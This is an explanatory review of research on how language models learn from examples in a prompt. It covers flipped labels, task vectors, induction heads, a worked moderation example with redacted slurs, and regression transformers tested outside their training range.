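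When labels are abstract, a model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones has to learn only whether "foo" means good or bad, not where the line between good and bad lies. It has to learn the boundary between categories only when the categories themselves are new. For example, one prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) pairs "kludom trolom blidom" with "quil" and "tratak grodak gridak" with "zorp". Words ending in -om go with "quil" and words ending in -ak go with "zorp", a rule the model could not have learned before seeing the prompt.

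Wang and colleagues found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger.

Small models still rely heavily on meaningful label names in content moderation. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) used open models of up to about 8 billion weights to detect advertisements for drugs, gambling, forged documents and other illicit goods. The system wrongly flagged 8% of harmless texts with meaningful labels and 42% without them.

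### Why larger models may be easier to mislead

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation. They analyse a much simplified transformer that predicts a number from the input-output pairs in its prompt. The inputs vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. The model's "size" is r, the number of directions its attention can use (formally, the rank of a weight matrix). They prove that the best model of size r keeps the r directions along which inputs vary most and discards the rest.

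Each direction the model keeps has a cost, because it must estimate that direction's effect on the output from the few examples in the prompt. Suppose that the task depends only on directions that a small model already covers. A larger model of size r′ then has an additional squared error of approximately

```
(r′ − r) / M × (S + σ²)
```

where M is the number of examples, S is the strength of the true signal and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Take r = 2, r′ = 10, M = 16 and S = 1. With clean labels the larger model's extra error is 8/16 × 1 = 0.5, and with a noise variance of 1 it doubles to 1.0. With 160 examples these figures shrink to 0.05 and 0.1.

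The theory therefore predicts that wrong labels harm larger models more, and that adding examples reduces the difference. It does not predict that smaller models are better overall, because a small model that has discarded a direction the task depends on will miss it however many examples the prompt contains.

Shi and colleagues obtained a similar result for a second simplified model, in which size is the number of attention heads (units that each compare parts of the prompt differently). With eight features, two of them important, the smaller model needs four heads and the larger has eight. The expected square of the noise is half as large in the smaller model. Shi and colleagues also flipped labels for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and the larger models lost more accuracy.

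This explanation works better for occasional wrong labels than for a complete reversal. The simplified regression model adds up the outputs in its prompt, weighting each by how its input relates to the new one. If every output changes sign, so does the prediction, whatever the model's size. Each task and its opposite were also equally common in pretraining, so the model has no prior preference to overcome. The mathematics shows why a large model might be more sensitive to a prompt in which a quarter of the labels are wrong, but it doesn't explain why a small language model keeps calling a bad review negative when the labels in all 32 examples are reversed.

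### A platform rule worked by hand

Suppose a platform removes hateful posts but allows reclaimed slurs, meaning slurs that members of the targeted group use about themselves. Its prompt does not state the rule and relies on eight examples:

```
Apply this platform's rules. Answer allow or remove.

1. Proud [slur] here, five years out this week.       allow
2. Get out of our town, you [slur].                   remove
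3. We [slur]s are marching on Saturday, come along.   allow
4. No [slur] should be teaching children.             remove
5. I'm the only [slur] in my office and I love it.    allow
6. That [slur] deserved the beating.                  remove
7. The bus was late again.                            allow
8. People from that country are vermin.               remove
```

Suppose the model already classifies any post containing a slur as hate speech. If it only recognises the task, it uses the short posts and the labels "allow" and "remove" to identify the task as moderation, then applies its existing definition. It will remove "As a [slur], I felt seen by this film", and changing the labels of posts 1, 3 and 5 to "remove" would not affect its answer. If it learns the rule from the examples, it will allow the new post, and changing those three labels should change its answer.

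Only those three examples carry any information about the exception, because the usual rule and the platform's rule agree on the other five. Suppose an idealised model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the usual rule, and each label has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Each reclaimed slur labelled "allow" is then nine times as probable under the platform's rule (0.9 against 0.1). Three of them multiply the odds by 9³ = 729, which leaves the usual rule slightly ahead at 1,000 to 729. A fourth would put the platform's rule ahead by about 6.6 to 1, whereas a hundred more posts about buses would not change the odds. The numbers are invented and real models need not calculate this way, but the example shows why a prompt should concentrate on cases where the policy differs from common usage.

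A model can also learn the wrong rule. Posts 1, 3 and 5 are in the first person, and none of the removed posts is, so the rule "Allow anything in the first person" fits all eight examples as well as the real policy does.

| New post | Recognises the task only | Learns the rule | Learns the first-person shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a [slur], I felt seen by this film. | remove | allow | allow |
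| Another [slur] on the school board. Disgusting. | remove | remove | remove |
| I don't want [slur]s living in my building. | remove | remove | allow |

The model's label for the first post shows whether it has departed from its prior concept of hate speech, and its label for the third shows whether it has learned the right exception. Flipped-label experiments measure only whether the model departs from its prior concept.

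### Can small models flip after all?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim that open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels. It tests eight such models with up to eight flipped examples, and its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. Those two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that had learned the reversal perfectly.

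His accuracy figures are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% on film reviews with no examples, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. It gave the flipped answer 52.6% of the time, so the examples had a large effect but didn't fully override the labels' ordinary meaning. One flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks, and accuracy was still falling at eight. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which a flipped example contradicts, so a model that kept to the ordinary meaning was arguably following its instructions.

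*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reaches the opposite conclusion with even smaller models, of about 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The researchers consistently swapped the answers in tasks such as hate-speech classification, gave up to 32 examples, and scored the models against the swapped answers. Every model did better than with no examples, and transformers gained most as the number of examples grew. But this baseline is easy to beat, because a competent model without examples gives the ordinary answer and scores low. A rise from 20% to 45% would count as a substantial gain, even though the model would still give the ordinary answer more often than not.

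These results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. Flipped examples move small models towards the reversed answer, and more examples move them further, but eight may not move them more than halfway. Including reasoning in the examples may help. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* disputes the claim that small models cannot flip their answers, reporting that an 8-billion-weight model did so on tasks with a fixed set of options when the examples included worked reasoning. Yet *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that examples alone did very poorly when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a task about following directions. Fine-tuning did much better, so a team that needs a small model to apply an unusual mapping reliably has some reason to fine-tune it.

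### Larger models and real conflicts

By 2026, a common concern was that leading models follow examples too readily. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 prompts around false rules in physics, history and five other subjects. Each prompt contains a rule, several examples that obey it, and a question about the real world. The wording hints that the rule is, for instance, someone's personal theory, but there is no explicit statement that it is false. Among answers that matched either reality or the false rule, 55.08% of GPT-5.6 Sol's matched reality, compared with 13.56% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The other four leading models scored between 37% and 45%.

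In Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of realistic answers by an average of 29.83 points, compared with 7.53 for removing only the stated rule. Model size mattered less than the 2023 results would suggest. The share of realistic answers was 27.58% for the model with 0.6 billion weights and 24.12% for the one with 14 billion. So even a very small model usually followed the false rule, although it may have had little knowledge of the facts to override.

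Li and colleagues also found that methods that train models to follow examples, such as symbol tuning, lowered accuracy on the real-world questions by up to 14.95 points. Their alternative trains a model on matching prompts in which the demonstrated rule sometimes applies and sometimes does not. It raised accuracy on those questions by an average of 9.20% over the original models and also improved ordinary in-context learning.

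Models' prior judgments about toxicity seem harder to change. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five main datasets of toxic or hateful posts. Four random examples, balanced between the two labels, raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.5%. Across all the prompts that added definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of the errors they had made without them, but only 20.8% of the errors in which they had reported more than 90% confidence. Larger models were not consistently easier to correct. Mistral-Small-24B corrected 44.2% of its errors, while Llama-3.1-70B corrected 31.3%.

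The choice of examples probably explains much of the contrast with the false physics rules. Li and colleagues chose examples that clearly demonstrate one rule, while four random posts may not include any that the model labels differently from the dataset. Some of the "errors" may also reflect questionable gold labels, which a model should not learn.

A written definition alone does not settle such conflicts. Mishra and colleagues swapped the category definitions in three sets of political texts but kept the category names. Without examples, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in only 3 to 13% of cases and kept to the original categories in 21 to 56%. Adding similar past cases with their old labels did not help. When every definition had moved to a different name, F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02, and it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 once the researchers relabelled the same cases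 to match the new definitions. A moderation team that rewrites its policy but leaves old decisions in the prompt may find that the model still applies the old policy. The reclaimed-slur rule could be even harder for a model to follow, because it divides an existing category, whereas Mishra and colleagues only swapped the names of intact ones.

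## What examples change inside the model

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the prompt and observed the answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads carry information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current and earlier positions, then adds the weighted average of their contents to that position's vector. Information from the examples can reach the position where the answer begins only through attention, so most of this research concerns attention heads.

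### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the tokens so far are A B C A. An attention head in an earlier layer has added to each position a record of the token before it:

```
position        1    2    3    4
token           A    B    C    A
preceded by     -    A    B    C
```

At position 4, the induction head compares the current token, A, with the bottom row. It finds a match at position 2, attends to that position, and raises the probability of B, the token there. This works for any A and B, even if they never appeared together in training.

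In the moderation prompt from the first section, every answer follows "Label:". At the final "Label:", an induction head would attend to the words that came after each earlier "Label:", making "hateful" and "not hateful" more probable than other continuations. This conveys the label space but not which label is right. A looser version of the mechanism that matched similar as well as identical text could favour the label of the most similar post.

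*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such heads, including the looser kind, account for most in-context learning. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of log likelihood) early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, never showed much of this improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could form the circuit, one-layer models improved too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage.

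For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence, some of it from 15 snapshots taken during training. Their measure also covers any use of earlier text, including repeated names. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times earlier. A model can become much better at this kind of copying without becoming better at learning a task from examples.

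### A task stored in one vector

In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can reproduce much of the effect of a few-shot prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They replaced the last input with a dummy, "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The second run had no access to the examples, and the saved vector contained nothing about corn.

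Across 18 simple tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy. Without the saved vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. A model given examples of taking the last item in a list took the last item 95% of the time, but when a vector for taking the first item was inserted into the same kind of prompt, it took the first item 78% of the time.

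Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced information about the task to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output over prompts with correct examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads into a function vector, which they added to the model's state about a third of the way through its layers.

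| Accuracy (%) | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| No examples, with function vector | 57.5 | 83.8 |
| Shuffled answers | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| Shuffled answers, with function vector | 90.8 | 96.5 |

The figures are averages over six tasks and include only inputs that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The first row is low because the prompt contained no instruction. The word "hot" alone doesn't specify whether the model should give the opposite, the plural or the French. The vector supplies that information, and a written instruction might supply much of it too. These experiments show that a compact signal can specify a task, but not that the examples taught the model any opposites.

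The third row contrasts with the random-label experiment of 2022. With shuffled answers, GPT-J failed on about 61% of the items it could otherwise get right. A sentiment prompt with wrong labels still shows the model the only two possible answers, but a shuffled list of opposites shows it little more than that the answer is a word.

### Copying or identifying the task

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head for induction, using repeated sequences of random tokens, and for its contribution to function vectors, using Todd and colleagues' procedure. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But in most models, the top heads on one score still ranked around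 the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

This relation makes a simple removal experiment misleading. Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, which removes whatever was specific to the prompt. They gave the model ten examples and tested it on 19 tasks not used to choose the heads. Removing the top induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when they repeated the test and spared any head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds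 of head mattered about equally.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. On that measure, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two papers therefore differ more in what they count as in-context learning than in their findings about the heads. The newer evidence favours task identification over literal copying as the explanation for how models solve a task from examples.

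The selection method biases the comparison somewhat. Function-vector heads are selected for restoring correct answers in few-shot prompts, so removing them would be expected to hurt few-shot performance. Testing on separate tasks reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The two mechanisms may also be stages of one development. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction.

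In classification, copying labels may matter more. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for one set of attention heads that favours the allowed labels over all other words and another that favours the correct label over the wrong ones. Their main tests used Llama 3 8B, seven datasets and eight examples per prompt. Removing the top 3% of heads of the first kind cut the share of answers that were allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the second kind reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually gave an allowed label but more often the wrong one.

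Induction heads largely belonged to the first group, and removing them had a similar effect. This agrees with the moderation example above, where an induction head promotes both labels without favoring either.

Yang and colleagues call the two functions task recognition and task learning, but the second name is too strong. A head that pushes a glowing review towards "positive" may be using knowledge from pretraining rather than anything learned from the prompt. Their better evidence is that removing the task-learning heads still hurt accuracy when the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". These heads therefore do seem to help apply mappings that exist only in the prompt.

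### What kind of training produces the ability

Nobody designed GPT-3's training to teach it to use examples. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which features of the training data could have taught it to. They trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label except the last, whose label the model had to predict. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. The test used new characters, randomly labelled 0 or 1, so the model had to rely on the examples in the sequence.

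Models passed this test only if their training data had two properties. The data had to be bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence and then not for a long while, as a surname does in news reports. It also had to contain many different characters, each rare. Performance improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. It also improved when a character's label could differ between sequences, as a word's meaning can between texts, and when the drawings of a character varied more. All these conditions make memorising harder or looking back at earlier examples more useful.

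The same changes made models worse at recalling labels from training. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making a few characters very common and most of them rare. The balance was best when a character's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, as with words in many languages. The model memorised common characters and relied on the sequence for new ones. This could explain why models trained on text learn both facts and how to use examples, although the experiments used images and small networks.

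In-context learning can also fade as training continues. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a similar task for much longer. It first learned to use the pairing of characters and labels in the prompt, then gradually switched to a hybrid strategy. The final model had memorized each character's label during training but could output it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, no matter which character it was paired with.

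A model using this hybrid would do well on a random-label test if the right label appeared at least once and fail if it never appeared, as Liu's small language models did. The hybrid shows that ordinary training can produce a model that needs to see the labels but ignores how they are paired with inputs, though the resemblance does not prove that language models use the same circuit. The strategies also shared components. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, while heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current one instead.

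Whether a network memorises its tasks or learns to solve new ones depends on how many tasks it trains on. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each with its own probabilities for which of ten symbols follows the current one. With few processes, the network used the prompt to identify the process and then recalled its stored probabilities. With enough processes, it used an induction head to estimate the probabilities from the prompt, which also worked for processes it had never seen. With an intermediate number, it first learned the general method and later switched to memorisation. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such switches as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts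 the training data and how complex it is.

In the memorising network, the circuit that identified the process condensed the prompt into a task vector. This circuit worked with a shorter prompt than the general method but failed on new processes. A task vector can therefore be a sign of recognition, and a model that has one may still be unable to learn an unfamiliar task. However, Gibson and colleagues also found that a similar circuit could generalise under some architectural settings, so a task vector isn't conclusive evidence of recognition.

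A model may need separate training even to recognize which task the examples show. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, taught a small transformer artificial facts, then gave it prompts of the form "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". It had learned the equivalent of "Parthenon is in Greece", but its accuracy was near zero because the prompt didn't state which kind of fact to give. After fine-tuning on prompts in this style for half of the subjects, it could answer for the other half too. The pretraining sequences were much more uniform than real text, which contains plenty of lists and tables, so large models may well learn this skill without separate fine-tuning.

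### Do more examples stop helping?

If a model compresses its examples into a signal that identifies the task, more examples should add little once the task is clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough test of this because it reports Llama-13B's accuracy with zero to four examples. The paper's two-way tasks combine a mapping with its reverse, such as turning lowercase letters into capitals and capitals into lowercase.

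| Accuracy (%) by number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 6.9 | 69.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| Simple algorithms | 15.6 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Translation | 7.0 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Word forms | 12.4 | 56.2 | 76.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 |
| Two-way tasks | 8.3 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 62.2 | 67.2 |

The first two rows fit the prediction well. One example adds about 60 points of accuracy, and the fourth adds nothing. On the two-way tasks, the fourth example still adds five points, partly because these tasks take more examples to identify. A single example can't show that the mapping runs in both directions.

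But Dong and colleagues also found that one vector cannot hold everything that several examples convey. They argue that an inserted task vector acts like a single example blended from the originals. In their simplified transformer, one example yields only a rank-one matrix W, whose outputs are all multiples of one fixed vector. Suppose W must turn x into y and y back into x. Both x and y are then outputs of W, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to y gives cWx = cy = c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1. W can therefore perform both mappings only if y is x or −x.

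Llama-7B behaved much as this predicts. With ten ordinary examples, it switched the case of letters in both directions with 100% accuracy. With a task vector, it scored 91% and 99% on the two directions separately but only 55% on the combined task, usually producing the right letter but not reliably in the right case. The exceptions were copying (98%) and opposites (73%), which correspond roughly to c = 1 and c = −1. In Llama-13B, a task vector with no examples in the prompt averaged 72.3% accuracy across all task types, about the same as two ordinary examples (72.9%) and well below four (81.5%).

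Harder tasks expose the same weakness. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, report that fixed vectors fail when an answer requires several steps of reasoning about the input. They show that the effect of examples on any attention head has an exact form:

```
output with examples = w × (output with the examples masked) + b
```

Here b is what the head retrieves from the examples, and w is the share of its attention on the rest of the prompt. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the examples, w is 0.7. A fixed vector can imitate b, but the first term depends on the input. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over a set of inputs and applied the averages to new inputs without examples in the prompt. In four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, this method recovered more of the benefit of examples overall than fixed vectors did.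 Averaging the values from separate batches also let the method use many more examples.

That last result exposes a gap in the original inference, because a compressed signal can keep improving with more examples. A poll's average is a single number, but it gets more accurate as more people answer. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) found that task vectors in Pythia-2.8B converged as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, on tasks such as deciding whether one number divides another, but were still moving well after the tenth example. The evidence is visual, from two-dimensional plots, and does not show how much the later movement improved accuracy.

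The behavioural results show the same split. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, extra examples helped large models when the labels were abstract and the model had to learn the mapping from the prompt, but not when the labels were random. So a few examples may be enough for a model to recognise that it is moderating posts, while learning a platform's own exceptions could take many more.

### A signal tied to its format

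Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work outside the prompts they come from. In GPT-J, they produced the right answer an average of 40.0% of the time across 20 other prompt templates without examples. But those templates changed only details such as the words and punctuation around each input and answer.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including opposites, from four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They used three kinds of prompts: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple-choice. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between the open-ended and multiple-choice formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format were very similar even when the relations differed.

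The researchers then added the vectors for opposites to an English prompt that ended with "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. The vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised that of an opening bracket. The model had apparently stored the relation together with the form of the answer.

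Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represented a relation in much the same way in every format. Vectors built from these heads favoured "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points, but across the experiments they usually had a weaker effect than function vectors used in their original format. The five strongest heads of this kind did not overlap with the five strongest function-vector heads in any of the models. The models therefore contain a more general representation of the task than the one through which examples mainly act. This could help explain why the benefit of examples sometimes fails to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. However, the experiment changed the language and the type of question, which is a different kind of shift from the one in a moderation prompt whose examples are short posts and whose test input is a long essay.

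## Regression models tested outside their training range

Researchers train small transformers from scratch on only pairs of numbers so that they can control exactly how far a prompt lies from the model's training data. Each prompt lists several inputs x with their outputs f(x), and the model must predict the output for one more input.

The researchers choose the function f, so they know the right answer. They also set the ranges from which functions and inputs are drawn during training, and can double or triple either range at test time. They compare the transformer with ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line by minimizing the total squared error. Given enough examples without noise, least squares recovers a linear function exactly, however steep it is, so if a transformer fails on the same prompt, the prompt still contained enough information to find the function.

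### Learning a linear function from the prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version of this experiment. Its transformer had 9.5 million weights and the same design as GPT-2. Each function had the form f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, where the 20 inputs and the 20 coefficients came from a standard normal distribution. The model was trained on 32 million prompts, each with a new function.

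Twenty noiseless examples determine a linear function's 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no error with 20 or more. The transformer's error on new functions was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, where always answering zero would give an error of 1. Memorization cannot explain this, because even the best of the 32 million coefficient lists from training would give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 functions did nearly as well, although the best of its stored lists would give an error of about 0.5.

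This is task learning in a clear form. But every function was linear and every prompt came from the training distribution. Garg and colleagues therefore also changed the prompts. In one test, every coordinate kept the same sign across all the examples, while the test input had signs of its own. This is a query shift, and the model coped well, with an error of 0.004 after 40 examples. Rescaling the prompt gave a more mixed result:

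| Error with 40 examples, by scaling factor | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients scaled | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs scaled | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

Tripling the inputs has the same effect on the outputs as tripling the coefficients, because w·(3x) = (3w)·x. Yet tripling the inputs produced about 20 times more error, so the size of the outputs cannot fully explain the problem. The model had learned a method that worked for many functions, but only for inputs about as large as those in training.

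Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, moved the inputs further from the training range. They trained models on ten-dimensional inputs centred on zero, then moved the centre by 2 in every coordinate (a mild shift) or by 4 (a severe one). The severe shift puts the centre about four times as far from zero as a typical training input. The examples and the test input moved together (a covariate shift). Transformers degraded gracefully under the mild shift and handled it better than a simpler network built for the task. Under the severe shift, neither kind of network could learn from the examples. The models' ranking on familiar prompts also did not predict their ranking on shifted ones.

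The training objective helps explain why regression models can fail outside their training range. Training with squared error rewards a model for predicting the average output given the prompt, and in this setting the best predictions match those of least squares or a closely related method. But training tests the model only on prompts that are likely to appear in training. Two models can agree on all of those prompts and differ on others, depending on their architecture and training procedure. Matching least squares on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model computes least squares.

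### Identifying a task

A different account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model begins with a prior probability for each task, which reflects pretraining, and the examples raise the probability of the tasks that fit them:

```
P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(y₁ | x₁, task) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, task)

P(y | x, prompt) = sum over tasks of P(y | x, task) × P(task | prompt)
```

The prediction is an average over known tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples. The earlier reclaimed-slur calculation used the same rule with only two hypotheses.

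Xie and colleagues (2022) proved that in-context learning works this way for an artificial language in which each document follows one of several hidden patterns, though only as the number of examples grows without limit. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to a finite number of examples and a much wider class of pretraining data. They modeled pretraining data as a mixture of tasks, with no labels showing which text belongs to which task. They proved that the task can be identified from a prompt with enough examples, and that the number needed grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. They concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it, and cited the random-label experiment of Min and colleagues in support.

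The proof requires that tasks be distinguishable, that neighbouring examples be roughly independent, and that no token be impossible. It also requires every task to have at least some minimum prior probability, so the guarantee doesn't cover a task that was absent from pretraining.

A small calculation shows what can happen to such a task. Suppose pretraining contained only two functions, y = x and y = −x, equally often, with noise of variance 1 added to every output. The true function in the prompt is y = 0.3x. The prompt has ten examples, all at x = 1, with outputs that average 0.3. For normally distributed noise, the log odds in favour of y = x are half the difference between the two functions' total squared errors:

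```
log odds = ½ Σ(yᵢ + 1)² − ½ Σ(yᵢ − 1)²
         = 2 Σyᵢ
         = 2 × 10 × 0.3 = 6
```

The odds are therefore e⁶, or about 400 to 1, in favour of the wrong function. The table shows the prediction at x = 1 as the number of examples increases, with their average fixed at 0.3. For comparison, the last column shows the prediction if pretraining had included every slope, drawn from a standard normal distribution.

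| Examples | Odds for y = x over y = −x | Prediction if only two slopes are possible | Prediction if any slope is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 6 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 403 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 163,000 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

When only slopes of 1 and −1 are available, the model's prediction after one example is nearly right, but only because it still gives weight to both slopes. More examples shift that weight toward a wrong slope. After ten examples, the prediction's squared distance from the true value of 0.3 is 0.48, compared with 0.09 with no examples. When every slope is available, the same examples bring the prediction steadily closer to the true value.

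The last column also shows why the contrast between identifying a task and learning it can be misleading. If the prior contains every linear function, identifying the right one amounts to regression, which most people would call learning. The distinction matters when the prior is narrow compared with the range of tasks the model will be given.

### The nearest function from pretraining

Trained transformers often behave as this account predicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on the other two families. With enough examples, a model's error approached the error obtained by using gradient descent to fit a function from its training family to the same examples. For instance, the model trained on linear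 functions handled quadratic data much as if it were finding the best linear fit. Its error even spiked when the number of examples equalled the number of input dimensions, as is known to happen with fitted linear models.

This also explains an apparent success in Garg and colleagues' experiments. Their transformer trained on small neural networks could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.05 after 50 examples and 0.01 after 100. A neural network can represent a linear function, so these functions were still within the family the model was trained on.

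When a model has trained on several families, it has to choose among them. Wang and colleagues trained one model on all three and gave it four unfamiliar kinds of function, including cubics and square roots. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised models. They also analysed a simplified case mathematically, in which the relative weight of two pretraining tasks α and β after the prompt is

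```
(prior of α / prior of β) × exp(input similarity + fit)
```

Under mild assumptions, the fit term is never negative when α has the lower squared error on the examples. In the two-slope calculation, the squared error for y = x is lower by 1.2 per example, and half the total difference over ten examples is the same 6. The input term favours whichever task had inputs more like those in the prompt. A model may therefore give more weight to a pretraining task whose inputs resemble the prompt's, even when another task explains the labels equally well.

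Wang and colleagues then built a numerical version of the task with meaningless labels, which Pan and colleagues had used as evidence of task learning. The model first had to compute a linear function of the input, which stands in for judging whether a review is positive. It then had to find an example with the same result and copy its label, which stands in for learning that "foo" means positive. Models trained with a wide enough variety of labels could handle labels they had never seen. But when the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, the models failed, even though the right label appeared in the prompt. Training with more varied labels did not help.

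So a model may be able to learn new names for categories it already knows, but not new categories. The result supports the earlier reading of the "foo" and "bar" experiments, but it does not show that large language models have the same limit.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on words assigned to ten classes by a random linear rule applied to the model's own word vectors. Accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing, although the model did much better when it could find the same word earlier in the prompt and copy the answer. The test is harsh because the vectors have thousands of coordinates, so any method would need a great many examples to learn an arbitrary rule over them. The researchers reply that a GPT-2 trained on the task could do it. That shows a transformer can learn the task, but not that a general-purpose model should be able to do it.

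In a more natural test, a language model classified sentences that could be sorted by sentiment, type or location, with meaningless strings as labels. The model used the right criterion more often as it saw more examples. It had presumably learned all three criteria in pretraining, so the examples only had to show which one applied.

### How much variety training needs

If a narrow prior causes the trouble, more varied training should reduce it. Chan and colleagues' work on handwritten characters and Gibson and colleagues' work on random processes both suggested that it does. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case of a transformer trained on a single task, telling waterbirds from landbirds. Its accuracy on the hardest groups of images was essentially the same with 512 examples as with two, because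 it had memorised the task and ignored the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the order of the image features differently in each training prompt, the one task became many, and the model began to use its examples.

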